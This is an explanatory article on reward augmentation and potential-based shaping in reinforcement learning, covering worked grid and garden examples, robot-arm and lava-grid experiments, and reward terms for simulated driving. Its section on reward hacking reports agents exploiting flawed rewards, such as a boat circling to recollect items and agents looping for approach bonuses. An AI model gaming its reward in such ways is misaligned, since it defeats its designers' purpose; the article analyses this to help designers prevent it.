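# Reward augmentation: adding terms to a reward to steer reinforcement learning toward chosen kinds of behaviour

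## What reward augmentation is, and how it differs from writing a reward

Reward augmentation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A designer adds a term to a reward that already trains the program to do a task, so that the program does the task in a particular way. For example, a simulated car rewarded for driving like a person can also be penalised for braking hard, and a language model rewarded for correct answers can get a little more reward for short ones. The technique is appealing because the designer has to describe only the feature that the existing reward leaves out. It is also easy to get wrong, because training maximises the sum of the two terms, which does not include the designer's reasons for adding the second.

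### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number, positive or negative. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as one drive or one game, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

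Many systems give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that is 100 steps ahead counts for about 3.7. Setting γ to 1 switches discounting off, which is safe when every episode is sure to end. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the episode is one whole response, typically with a single reward at the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that γ is usually set to 1 for language models, and points out that a lower γ would shrink the final reward more for longer responses and so favour short ones even with no added term.

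The reward that defines the task before anyone adds to it is the primary reward. It usually comes from one of four places:

- An environment score. Games supply one ready-made, such as points, or +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- An imitation critic. A second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent earns reward when the critic takes its behaviour for the expert's.
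- A human-preference model. People compare pairs of outputs, and a network learns from their choices to score new outputs.
- An automatic checker. A program tests whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether a piece of code passes its tests.

A language model can also act as the judge, though Yang and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour long answers. Most of these rewards are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the user wants. A win at chess is close to what the user wants, but a preference model's score only estimates what people would have chosen, and the estimate can be wrong.

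### Adding a term

Augmentation replaces the primary reward R with a sum:

R' = R + λF

F is the added term, a bonus or penalty that depends on what the agent does. The weight λ sets its strength relative to the primary reward. The agent typically receives only the total reward. The behaviour class is the set of behaviours the user hopes to get by adding F, such as all drives without hard braking or all correct answers under 200 words.

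Mathematically, R' is just another reward, and someone could have written it from scratch. The difference is in the design work. Writing a reward from scratch means deciding what the task is, which outcomes count and how much each counts against the others. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a car's reward may have to combine into one number: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. Someone who augments a reward starts with those decisions already made and chooses only which of the many ways of doing the task to favour. This saves a lot of work when R is a preference model, which nobody could write out by hand, but R' also keeps the flaws of R.

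The added term often covers something the original reward left out. For example, a driving reward may count progress but not passengers' comfort, as Knox and colleagues observe. A car trained on that reward may accelerate and jerk unpleasantly, and the natural fix is to add a penalty on harsh acceleration.

Nothing in the formula prevents F from overriding the original task, though. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the extreme case, where F = −R and has a weight of 1. The total reward is then always zero, so every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing.

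Adding a term is one way to change what an agent learns from. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this from replacing R with a learned or generated substitute, reassigning the reward the agent already gets, and leaving R alone while acting on the policy or the choice of tasks. This classification is Bahrpeyma's own, not a standard one. Adding a term has the practical advantage of keeping R in the sum, so the designer can train on R + λF, measure R separately and see how much the added term reduced it.

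### What the added term is for

Designers add terms for three reasons, and the reason decides what counts as success.

One reason to add a term is to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only at its goal may wander for a very long time before it gets any reward, and a small reward for getting closer gives it something to learn from early on. The designer wants the robot to reach the same final policy sooner, so a change in its final behaviour is a defect. Terms of one particular form, known as potential-based shaping, are proven to leave the optimal policies unchanged. Judging the agent on R alone makes sense in this case, and Bahrpeyma describes classical shaping that way.

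An added term can also separate policies that are equally good at the task. If two routes take the same time, they earn the same return, and training may settle on either. A small penalty on noise then gives the quieter route the higher return, with no increase in travel time.

The remaining aim is to give up some task reward for behaviour that the user values more. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) measures such a trade in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a target by passing two pillars that its controller could not observe, so it could learn their usual position only from the rewards it received over many episodes. With a penalty for collisions and a small cost for every step, the arm learned to pass very close to the pillars, with an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm. The collision penalty is zero whether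 the arm is one millimetre or one metre from a pillar, so as long as the arm avoids a collision, only the step cost matters, and that favours the tightest path.

Hao then added a penalty that begins 80 mm from the pillar's surface and grows with the square of the intrusion. The clearance rose to 47.9 mm. The path became about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached its target in 93.5% of trials, against 99.0% without the penalty. But the arm also became more robust. When Hao widened the pillars from the training radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, it still reached the target without a collision 89.4% of the time, against 9.5% without the penalty. The penalty did harm if judged only on speed or on reaching the target, but it was clearly worth having for what a factory would want from the arm.

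Hao also tried the alternative of making the collision penalty 25 or 50 times larger. On the widest pillars, 1 of 10 training runs with the smaller increase and 2 of 10 with the larger kept a safe success rate of at least half, compared with all 30 runs with the proximity penalty. Increasing λ does little if F is flat in the region where the behaviour needs to change. Hao tested only two larger collision penalties, on one simulated task, and does not rule out that an even larger one would do better, though it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

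Terminology varies between authors. Hao reserves "augmentation" for terms that change the optimal policy and contrasts it with potential-based shaping. Yang and colleagues call terms for answer length, format and style both "reward shaping" and "auxiliary rewards". *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its constant bonus as "reward shaping" in a section on "reward augmentation". In imitation learning, *InfoGAIL* (2017) used "reward augmentation" for an incentive added to the critic's reward, while *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving via Augmented Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) called nearly the same technique "reward shaping". In what follows, augmentation means adding any term to a primary reward that stays in place, shaping means adding a term only to speed up learning, and an auxiliary reward is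 any added term.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded particular habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. They studied eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the reward for good outcomes from the reward for habits. This makes it hard for a reader to tell how much encouraging the habits worsens the outcomes.

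### A robot and a flowerbed

For example, a delivery robot might work in a garden laid out in squares. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, and rewards are not discounted. Route A takes 4 steps and crosses two flowerbed squares. Route B goes round the bed in 7 steps and crosses none. The robot can also stay put, for a reward of 0. The return is 6 for route A, 3 for route B and 0 for staying put, so an agent that maximises the return takes route A, through the flowers.

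The gardener now adds a penalty p for every flowerbed square the robot enters. In the notation above, F is −1 for each such square and λ is p. Route A returns 6 − 2p and route B still returns 3, so B has the higher return once p exceeds 1.5. This threshold reflects the detour's three extra steps, which avoid two flowerbed squares, or one and a half steps per square. Setting p to 1 values a square of flowers at only one step, so the detour is not worth making. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) likewise notes that the relative sizes of its driving penalties express the designer's preferences.

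As long as the flower detector works, a high p does no harm. Route B is the best choice at p = 2 and at p = 2,000, so a large penalty looks like the cautious option.

But suppose the detector is a camera that mistakes one harmless square of painted paving on route B for flowers. Route B now returns 3 − p.

| | Primary reward only | Penalty, detector correct | Penalty, one false alarm on B |
|---|---|---|---|
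| Route A | 6 | 6 − 2p | 6 − 2p |
| Route B | 3 | 3 | 3 − p |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | A | A below p = 1.5, B above | A below p = 3, staying put above |

At p = 3 all three choices tie at zero. Route A is best when p is lower, and staying put is best when p is higher. Route B, the only one the gardener wants, is never strictly best. At p = 2 the gardener sees trampled flowers and raises the penalty. At p = 4 the robot never leaves its spot, so the penalty looks too high. The gardener could go back and forth for a long time without suspecting the camera.

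Published driving rewards have run into the same arithmetic, mostly from the side of too little penalty. Knox and colleagues took nine reward functions and computed the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the crash. They then asked how rare collisions had to be before each reward favoured driving over staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety is not the standard.)

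A realistic collision penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. Early in training the agent drives badly, so it may correctly learn that its best option is not to move. It then gathers no experience and never improves. The weight that is right for a finished policy can therefore be too high for a beginner. Knox and colleagues suggest beginning with a better starting policy, or with a small collision weight that rises to its true value as the driving improves. Another approach replaces the fixed penalty with a constraint, a required limit such as "no more than one flowerbed square in a hundred trips".

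### How an added term goes wrong

An added term is mis-specified when maximising it produces behaviour outside the class the user intended. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) introduced a classification of faulty proxies that researchers still use. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists its three categories as misweighting, ontological errors (roughly, the reward measures the wrong thing) and scope errors. For added terms, repeatable bonuses are worth counting separately because they add up differently.

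Sometimes the detector behind a reward term malfunctions, like the camera that mistakes paving for flowers. More often it works but measures something that only tends to accompany what the user wants. Avoiding lane changes usually goes with calm driving, for example, but Knox and colleagues note that penalizing lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Their general rule, taken from the standard textbooks, is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Under that rule, a penalty should apply to trampling a flower rather than to turning left near the flowerbed, even if most trampling starts with a left turn.

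A term can have the wrong weight. The flower penalty changes nothing at p = 1, and a high p stops the deliveries if the detector is faulty. A weight can also be wrong because two terms count the same harm. A driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs penalises the same dents twice. Designers rarely derive weights from anything. Of the research teams that Knox and colleagues contacted, eight described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This can fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, with unknown effects under others.

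A term has the **wrong scope** when it applies in too few situations or too many. If the gardener marks the flowerbeds but forgets the vegetables, a five-step route through the seedlings returns 5 whatever the value of p, which is always more than route B returns. If the penalty stays on in winter, when the beds are bare, the robot walks three extra steps per trip without protecting any plants.

**A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly.** Suppose the gardener replaces the penalty with a bonus b each time the robot steps onto a certain paving stone on route B. One pass raises B's return to 3 + b, so b has to exceed 3 to beat route A. But stepping off the stone and back on subtracts only 2 from the return and earns another b, so the robot gains by hopping on and off indefinitely whenever b exceeds 2. Any bonus large enough to make the robot choose route B therefore also keeps it from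 finishing the route. Giving the bonus at most once per trip solves the problem. Yang and colleagues describe the best-known real case, a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and did not complete the race.

### Reward hacking

The boat is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed, as with the misread paving, and the fix is to change what earns reward. In the other, the reward may be reasonable but the environment has a loophole. If the robot can bump the camera so that it points at the sky, mounting the camera more firmly would help more than changing the reward.

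*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a true reward and its proxy are hackable if some policy is strictly better than another by the proxy but strictly worse by the true reward. The garden with the faulty camera meets this definition. At p = 2 with a correct detector, route A returns 2 and route B returns 3. With the false alarm, A still returns 2 but B returns 1, reversing their order. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly defines mis-specification as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true order of preference.

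*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* stresses that such definitions don't measure how much damage to expect. A hackable reward might lead to the loss of a few flowers or to something much worse. A flaw in the reward also affects behaviour only if training finds a policy that exploits it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* studied this in four environments with deliberately faulty rewards, varying model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. A penalty that worked well on one agent may therefore fail on a more capable one.

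Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a faulty reward. Their objection is fair, and it applies to augmentation, where the fault may be in a term that somebody added to improve the behaviour. Yang and colleagues warn that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit, and say that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer less to exploit.

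A designer who adds a term therefore needs to check the result in a way that does not depend on that term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. In the garden, the designer would go out and look at the flowers instead of relying on the camera's count, which would show one trampled square for every trip along route B.

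## Added rewards that speed learning without changing the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which is quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, which probably helped.

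Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the extra reward only to speed up learning. A year later, three other researchers worked out the form such a reward should take to do this without changing the goal. Their proof also shows that a reward of this form can't be used to change what the agent finally does.

### Why a bonus for approaching pays for loops

Klassen reduces the bicycle example to a row of four positions leading to a goal. The last step into the goal gives a reward of 100, every other step gives −1, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal except the last. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives 1. Walking straight from the far end to the goal gives a total of 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. With one round trip on the way the agent gets 107, and with ten it gets 116. Another round trip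 always increases the total, so finishing is never optimal.

Discounting limits the return from a loop, but the limit may be too high to discourage looping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculated this limit for an agent that walks around a small grid. Their approach bonus is at most 0.118 for a step towards the goal. Stepping forward, turning round, stepping back and turning round again takes six actions, since each turn takes two. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a return of about 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

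The obvious fix is to penalize steps back. If each step back in Klassen's row carries an extra penalty of 3, a round trip returns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus. This is easy to get right in a row of four positions, but in a larger environment the penalties have to cancel the bonuses around every possible loop, including loops the designer hasn't thought of. One way to ensure this is to assign each state a number and, whenever the agent moves, add the new state's number minus the old state's number to the reward.

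### The theorem and the telescoping sum

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works. Call the number attached to a state its potential, Φ. A natural choice in navigation is minus the distance to the goal, so that the potential rises as the agent gets closer. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added term is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

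By the theorem, if F has this form, the same policies are optimal for R + F and for R.

The proof adds up what F contributes over a whole episode. The agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discounting multiplies the term at step t by γᵗ. The first three contributions are:

- Step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second line cancels with the third, and so on down the list. After T steps only the two ends survive:

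γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the first of these two terms is zero, F adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever the agent does. Every policy that starts from s₀ gets the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The same holds for single decisions. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally from then on. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that a version of this identity holds for any policy. A policy that falls 2 points short of the optimum therefore still does so after shaping is added, which matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

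Bahrpeyma cautions that the theorem allows individual steps of a loop to earn a positive shaping reward. But the discounted sum over the whole episode is still the same, so the agent gains nothing overall by looping.

### The conditions

The added rewards leave the goal unchanged only if the term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the term vanishes as long as Φ is bounded, meaning its size never exceeds some fixed limit. If Φ doubled at every step, then with γ = 0.9 the term would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step.

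In a task that ends, the leftover depends on where it ends. Suppose the delivery robot's garden has a pond, falling in ends the episode with no reward, and the gardener has carelessly given the pond a potential of 20 and the goal a potential of 0. Without discounting, a robot that drowns gets 20 more from the added term than a robot that delivers its parcel, and the parcel is worth only 10. The usual remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to a 2017 paper by Grześ, is to set Φ to zero at every state that ends an episode. A potential that the system learns for itself will not necessarily satisfy this, so the designer has to impose it. (Klassen's row breaks the rule harmlessly. It gives the goal a potential of 9, but there is only one place to finish, so every finished path gets the same 9.)

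A time limit differs slightly because it can stop the agent anywhere. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cut episodes off at 324 steps, when γᵀ has fallen to about 0.04, so the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 1 the leftover would not shrink, and for that case Klassen's version of the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other kind of added term preserves the optimal policy in every environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment or its rewards can therefore rely only on differences of potentials (apart from trivial changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number). Other terms can still leave the optimal policy unchanged in some environments, though people often overstate the result as ruling this out. For example, the flowerbed penalty at p = 1 is not a difference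 of potentials, yet the route through the flowers remains the best, returning 4 against 3 for the detour. In a garden where the detour takes only one extra step, the detour would return 5, and the same penalty would change the robot's route.

Later work has looked beyond potential-based terms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that every non-trivial environment has some added rewards that preserve the optimal policies but cannot be derived from a potential function.

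### Why a safe term cannot steer

Suppose the gardener tries to protect the flowers with a potential. Every flowerbed square gets Φ = −q, every other square gets 0, and there is no discounting. Entering the bed now subtracts q from the reward, moving between flowerbed squares adds nothing, and leaving the bed adds q back. The route through the flowers still returns 6 and the detour still returns 3, whether q is 1 or 1,000. The gardener's original penalty could change the robot's route because leaving the bed didn't cancel it.

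If two routes have the same return, a potential cannot favour the quieter one either, because it changes both returns by the same amount. To make a different class of behaviour optimal, a designer has to use a term that can change which policy is best, and then find out what else the term changes. Hao's proximity penalty, for example, penalises the robot arm for coming near a pillar and gives nothing back when the arm moves away. If moving away had cancelled the penalty, the best path would still have been the one that almost touched the pillars.

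A potential can give the agent a head start. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed this for algorithms that keep a table of estimated Q-values and correct it with experience. It compared a learner that receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros to one that receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections, and with the usual ways of picking actions they also behave identically. The potential works as a first guess about how good each state is, which further experience corrects.

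This also suggests that a good potential Φ(s) is the best return available from s. With that potential, the agent doesn't need to look ahead, because an optimal action scores zero on average as soon as the agent takes it, and any other action scores less than zero. Designers have to approximate these values, since if they knew them beforehand there would be nothing to learn. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, which Klassen describes, an agent crossed a grid in which each attempted move went the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

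### What the theory covers now

The 1999 theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed throughout training. Many current systems revise it as they learn, for instance by using the agent's value estimates as the potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to this case in 2012. The cancellation still works if the system uses the potential of each state as it stood when the agent left that state, and the potential of the next state as it stood when the agent arrived there.

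Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review finds that ordinary engineering can break this guarantee. Many algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly. If the software updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, neighbouring terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. Updating both restores the potential form, but the reward then changes every time the potential does, and the theorem does not cover how well an agent learns from a changing reward. When the potential depends on the learner's own internals, such as its current value estimates, any guarantee applies to a much larger problem that includes the learner as well as its environment. Bahrpeyma advises against claiming that the original task's optimal policies are preserved. The guarantee also does not apply when a system replaces R altogether, as some systems that use reward code written by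 language models do.

Researchers have tested newer methods mainly on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. These bonuses matter most in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that an agent without a bonus hardly learns. But they can also change the goal. In a well-known example from that game, called "dancing with skulls", the agent seeks out danger because danger keeps producing novelty.

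Forbes and colleagues tested several ways of adding such a bonus without changing the optimal policies. One adds the bonus as usual and subtracts the accumulated total on the last step of the episode. Another subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, and a third reduces the bonus to zero before training ends. All of them preserve the optimal policies under their assumptions, and all had worked in simpler environments. In Montezuma's Revenge, none of them did better than the unmodified bonus, and the agents never reached the optimal policies that these methods preserve.

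Their own method keeps two running estimates, one of future game reward and one of future bonuses. It cuts the bonus only when the bonus would make an inferior action look better than the best one, and only by enough to prevent this. It did better than the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Bahrpeyma states that the method's guarantee requires training to settle on a stable policy. The practical version also relies on learned estimates, which may be poor early in training.

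None of these results shows that shaping will help, and Bahrpeyma finds only partial answers to the question of whether it will. In the most intuitive one, Laud and DeJong (2003) measure the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When shaping reduces that number, their analysis bounds the learning time by the size of a critical part of the problem instead of the whole problem.

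### When shaping makes learning worse

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) studied settings in which potential-based shaping does harm and reported that it often impaired performance significantly.

The telescoping sum shows one way this can happen. Some algorithms update the policy in proportion to the return that follows each action, and shaping changes the return from any state s by −Φ(s). Suppose two actions lead to returns of 10 and 8, and the state has a potential of 500. The returns become −490 and −492. The difference is still 2, and the update is the same on average, but each update is noisier because the returns are much larger in magnitude. A potential close to the state's true value instead makes learning steadier.

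Gupta and colleagues proposed behaviour alignment reward functions, which blend the primary reward with an auxiliary reward supplied by the designer. A two-level optimisation sets the blend. At the inner level, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the current blend. At the outer level, the system measures how well that policy does on the primary reward alone and adjusts the blend to raise that score, so the auxiliary reward's influence depends on whether it helps the policy earn the primary reward. In experiments ranging from small problems to high-dimensional control, the method performed well even when the auxiliary reward was badly specified.

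Despite its name, the method is a way to speed up learning, and it serves a user with their own preference no better than a potential does. The outer level counts only the primary reward. If the gardener supplied the flower penalty as the hint, the outer level would learn to ignore it, because the route through the flowers earns more primary reward. The protection against a bad added term depends on that reward being right, but people who add a term to change behaviour usually do so because they think the primary reward is wrong.

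Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potentials directly. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. It learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores the lava, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third group of agents received a bonus for approaching and paid nothing for retreating, like the bicycle. These are the results with the larger view, for ten training runs each:

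| Added term | Runs that never learned | Average success at the end | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | 76% | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 3 of 10 | 61% | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0 of 10 | 93% | 29% |
| Approach bonus only | 10 of 10 | 0% | 8% |

The approach bonus used the same distance information as the straight-line potential, but agents that received it went round in loops in virtually every test episode. They also failed in all ten runs on an easier grid with a wall in place of the lava. Neither potential changes the optimal policy, but only the shortest-path one helped agents learn to cross the lava grid. The statistical evidence for its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view and stronger with the smaller one. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on how quickly agents learned.

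But it more than doubled the early deaths, because the rule that makes shaping safe requires every state that ends the episode, including lava, to have a potential of 0. Both potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so shaping rewards a step into the lava like a jump to the goal. Halfway along, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for that step, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, an agent that dies and an agent that reaches the goal receive the same discounted shaping total, but only the second also gets the task reward, so lava is never the best choice. An agent early in training has not yet learned this. In a simulator its mistakes waste only time, but using the same potential on a real machine could be expensive.

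It is still unexplained why 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned on the easier grid with the smaller view, though every run without shaping did. The researchers suspected a side effect of discounting. When the agent stands still, Φ(s′) equals Φ(s), so the added term is (γ − 1)Φ(s). If the potential is negative, this term is a small positive reward for standing still. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out did collect more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal, about 2.6 against 2.1.

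The researchers tested the idea by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end states, which turned the added reward into a small penalty. In theory this barely affects the ranking of policies. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the added reward cannot be the only cause of the failures. The study used two small grids and one set of training parameters, and the researchers chose this experiment after seeing the failures. The study is good evidence that learning can fail even when shaping leaves the optimum unchanged, but weak evidence about how often shaping will fail elsewhere.

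### What no reward of this kind can express

Even if a designer gives up the guarantee, there are behaviour classes that no added Markov term can produce. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some classes are beyond any Markov reward, which depends only on the current step: the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Adding a term doesn't remove this limit, because if R and F are both Markov rewards, so is R + λF for any weight λ.

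One way to define a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward captures the task if it makes exactly those policies optimal. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

A robot might pass through two doorways, X and Y, and be able to keep left or right at each. The user accepts left at X with right at Y, or right at X with left at Y, but not the same side at both. If a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then left must be a best action at X, because the first policy takes it there, and also at Y, because the second does. A policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so keeping left at both doorways is optimal too, even though the user has ruled it out.

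Changing the rewards can reorder the four policies, but it cannot rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. For example, a reward of 1 for keeping left at X and 1 for keeping right at Y gives the first acceptable policy a return of 2 without discounting, the second a return of 0, and each unacceptable policy a return of 1. If one acceptable policy is not optimal, switching its action at one of the doorways must give a policy that is at least as good, and either switch leads to an unacceptable policy.

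This limit will not matter to many users, who need the robot to follow the rule but do not care which way. They can reward the first policy and ignore the second. The limit matters when the user wants to leave the choice open, perhaps because another part of the system will make it later. The designer can then give the robot a memory. If the state at Y includes what the robot did at X, the reward can favour doing the opposite. For small environments with a known layout, Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists, which would spare a designer from tuning weights for a behaviour that no weight can produce.

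## Simulated driving: imitating drivers and searching for crashes

A potential-based term cannot change which policy is best, so researchers who wanted simulated cars to drive differently had to use terms that can. Their work spread the name "reward augmentation". *InfoGAIL*, written at MIT and Stanford in 2017, credits the idea to a 2015 paper by Englert and Toussaint on robot manipulation. In 2019, two papers from Stanford and the University of Illinois used the phrase in their full titles. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* added penalties to make simulated traffic behave more like real traffic. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, by Corso, Du and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to find pedestrian movements and sensor errors that would make a simulated car crash. Both groups wanted to test autonomous cars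 safely in simulation.

The first of the 2019 papers cites Ng and colleagues' policy invariance theorem when it introduces reward augmentation. However, its penalties aren't differences of potentials, and they are meant to change how the cars drive.

### Learning to pass for a human driver

Imitation learning uses recordings of human drivers in place of a hand-written driving reward. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict what the human did in each recorded situation. The network's small errors accumulate, because a car that drifts off the human's line soon meets situations that the recordings don't contain. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, trained the same network by cloning and by adversarial imitation. In ten-second simulations, about 15% of vehicles collided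 when the network was trained by cloning, compared with 0.4% when it was trained by adversarial imitation.

Adversarial imitation takes its reward from an imitation critic, the second network described earlier. In each round, the policy drives in the simulator, and the critic learns to score human actions above the policy's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise its score. If the policy comes to drive exactly like the human, the critic can no longer distinguish their actions. Ho and Ermon introduced this method in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL.

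The critic rewards only resemblance to the human driver, so the policy also learns the human's mistakes. *InfoGAIL* added a second reward that depends on the car's state. The paper describes this reward as giving the agent incentives "without interfering with the imitation learning process".

Most of the paper concerns a different problem, which is how to separate several driving styles in the same recordings, such as passing on the left and passing on the right. Its test of the added reward left the styles out. A human recorded 20 drives on a racing simulator, trying to go as fast as possible without a collision, and the added reward encouraged the car to drive faster. The researchers then removed one improvement at a time and measured the average distance the car travelled:

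| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 701.83 |
| GAIL with no improvements | 914.45 |
| All improvements except the store of past drives | 1031.13 |
| All improvements except the added reward | 1123.89 |
| All improvements except the new critic objective | 1177.72 |
| All improvements | 1226.68 |
| Human | 1203.51 |

The added reward increased the distance by about 9%, which moved the car from behind the human to slightly ahead. Some improvement was to be expected, since the reward was for speed and the score was distance. The store of past drives made nearly twice as much difference. The table gives one average per method with no measure of spread, so the 2% lead over the human may be noise. It also doesn't show whether the car still drove like the human. If the lead is real, the car had stopped imitating the human in at least one respect, which is hard to reconcile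 with the claim that the added reward doesn't interfere with imitation.

### A reward for staying alive

In its experiments on driving styles, *InfoGAIL* instead added a constant reward at every time step. A collision ends the episode, so a car that crashes loses that constant for every step it would otherwise have driven.

Adversarial imitation often needs a similar addition to the reward. Konstantinidis and colleagues explain that the critic usually identifies the simulated cars as simulated, which makes its reward negative on average. A car that loses reward at every step maximises its total by crashing as soon as it can, because a crash ends its episode. Their earlier system therefore added 5 to the critic's reward at each step. They say the constant doesn't change the optimal behaviour towards the critic, but this can't be true in general when a car can end its own episode.

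In terms of potentials, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the same as giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ). With c = 5 and γ = 0.95, that potential is −100. The shaping theorem requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode ends, but here the crash has a potential of −100, like every other state. The bonus works because it therefore makes surviving worth up to 100 more than crashing immediately.

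A fixed constant also protects the car less as the critic improves, because a better critic gives lower scores. Konstantinidis and colleagues replaced it with an offset, recalculated every round to keep the average reward at a chosen target. They tested this on their older network with recordings from two sources. The share of vehicles that collided fell from 1.09% to 0.67% on the first and from 1.38% to 0.70% on the second. The average distance between a simulated road user and its real counterpart after ten seconds hardly changed on the first (7.86 m to 7.79 m) but rose from 8.51 m to 9.05 m on the second.

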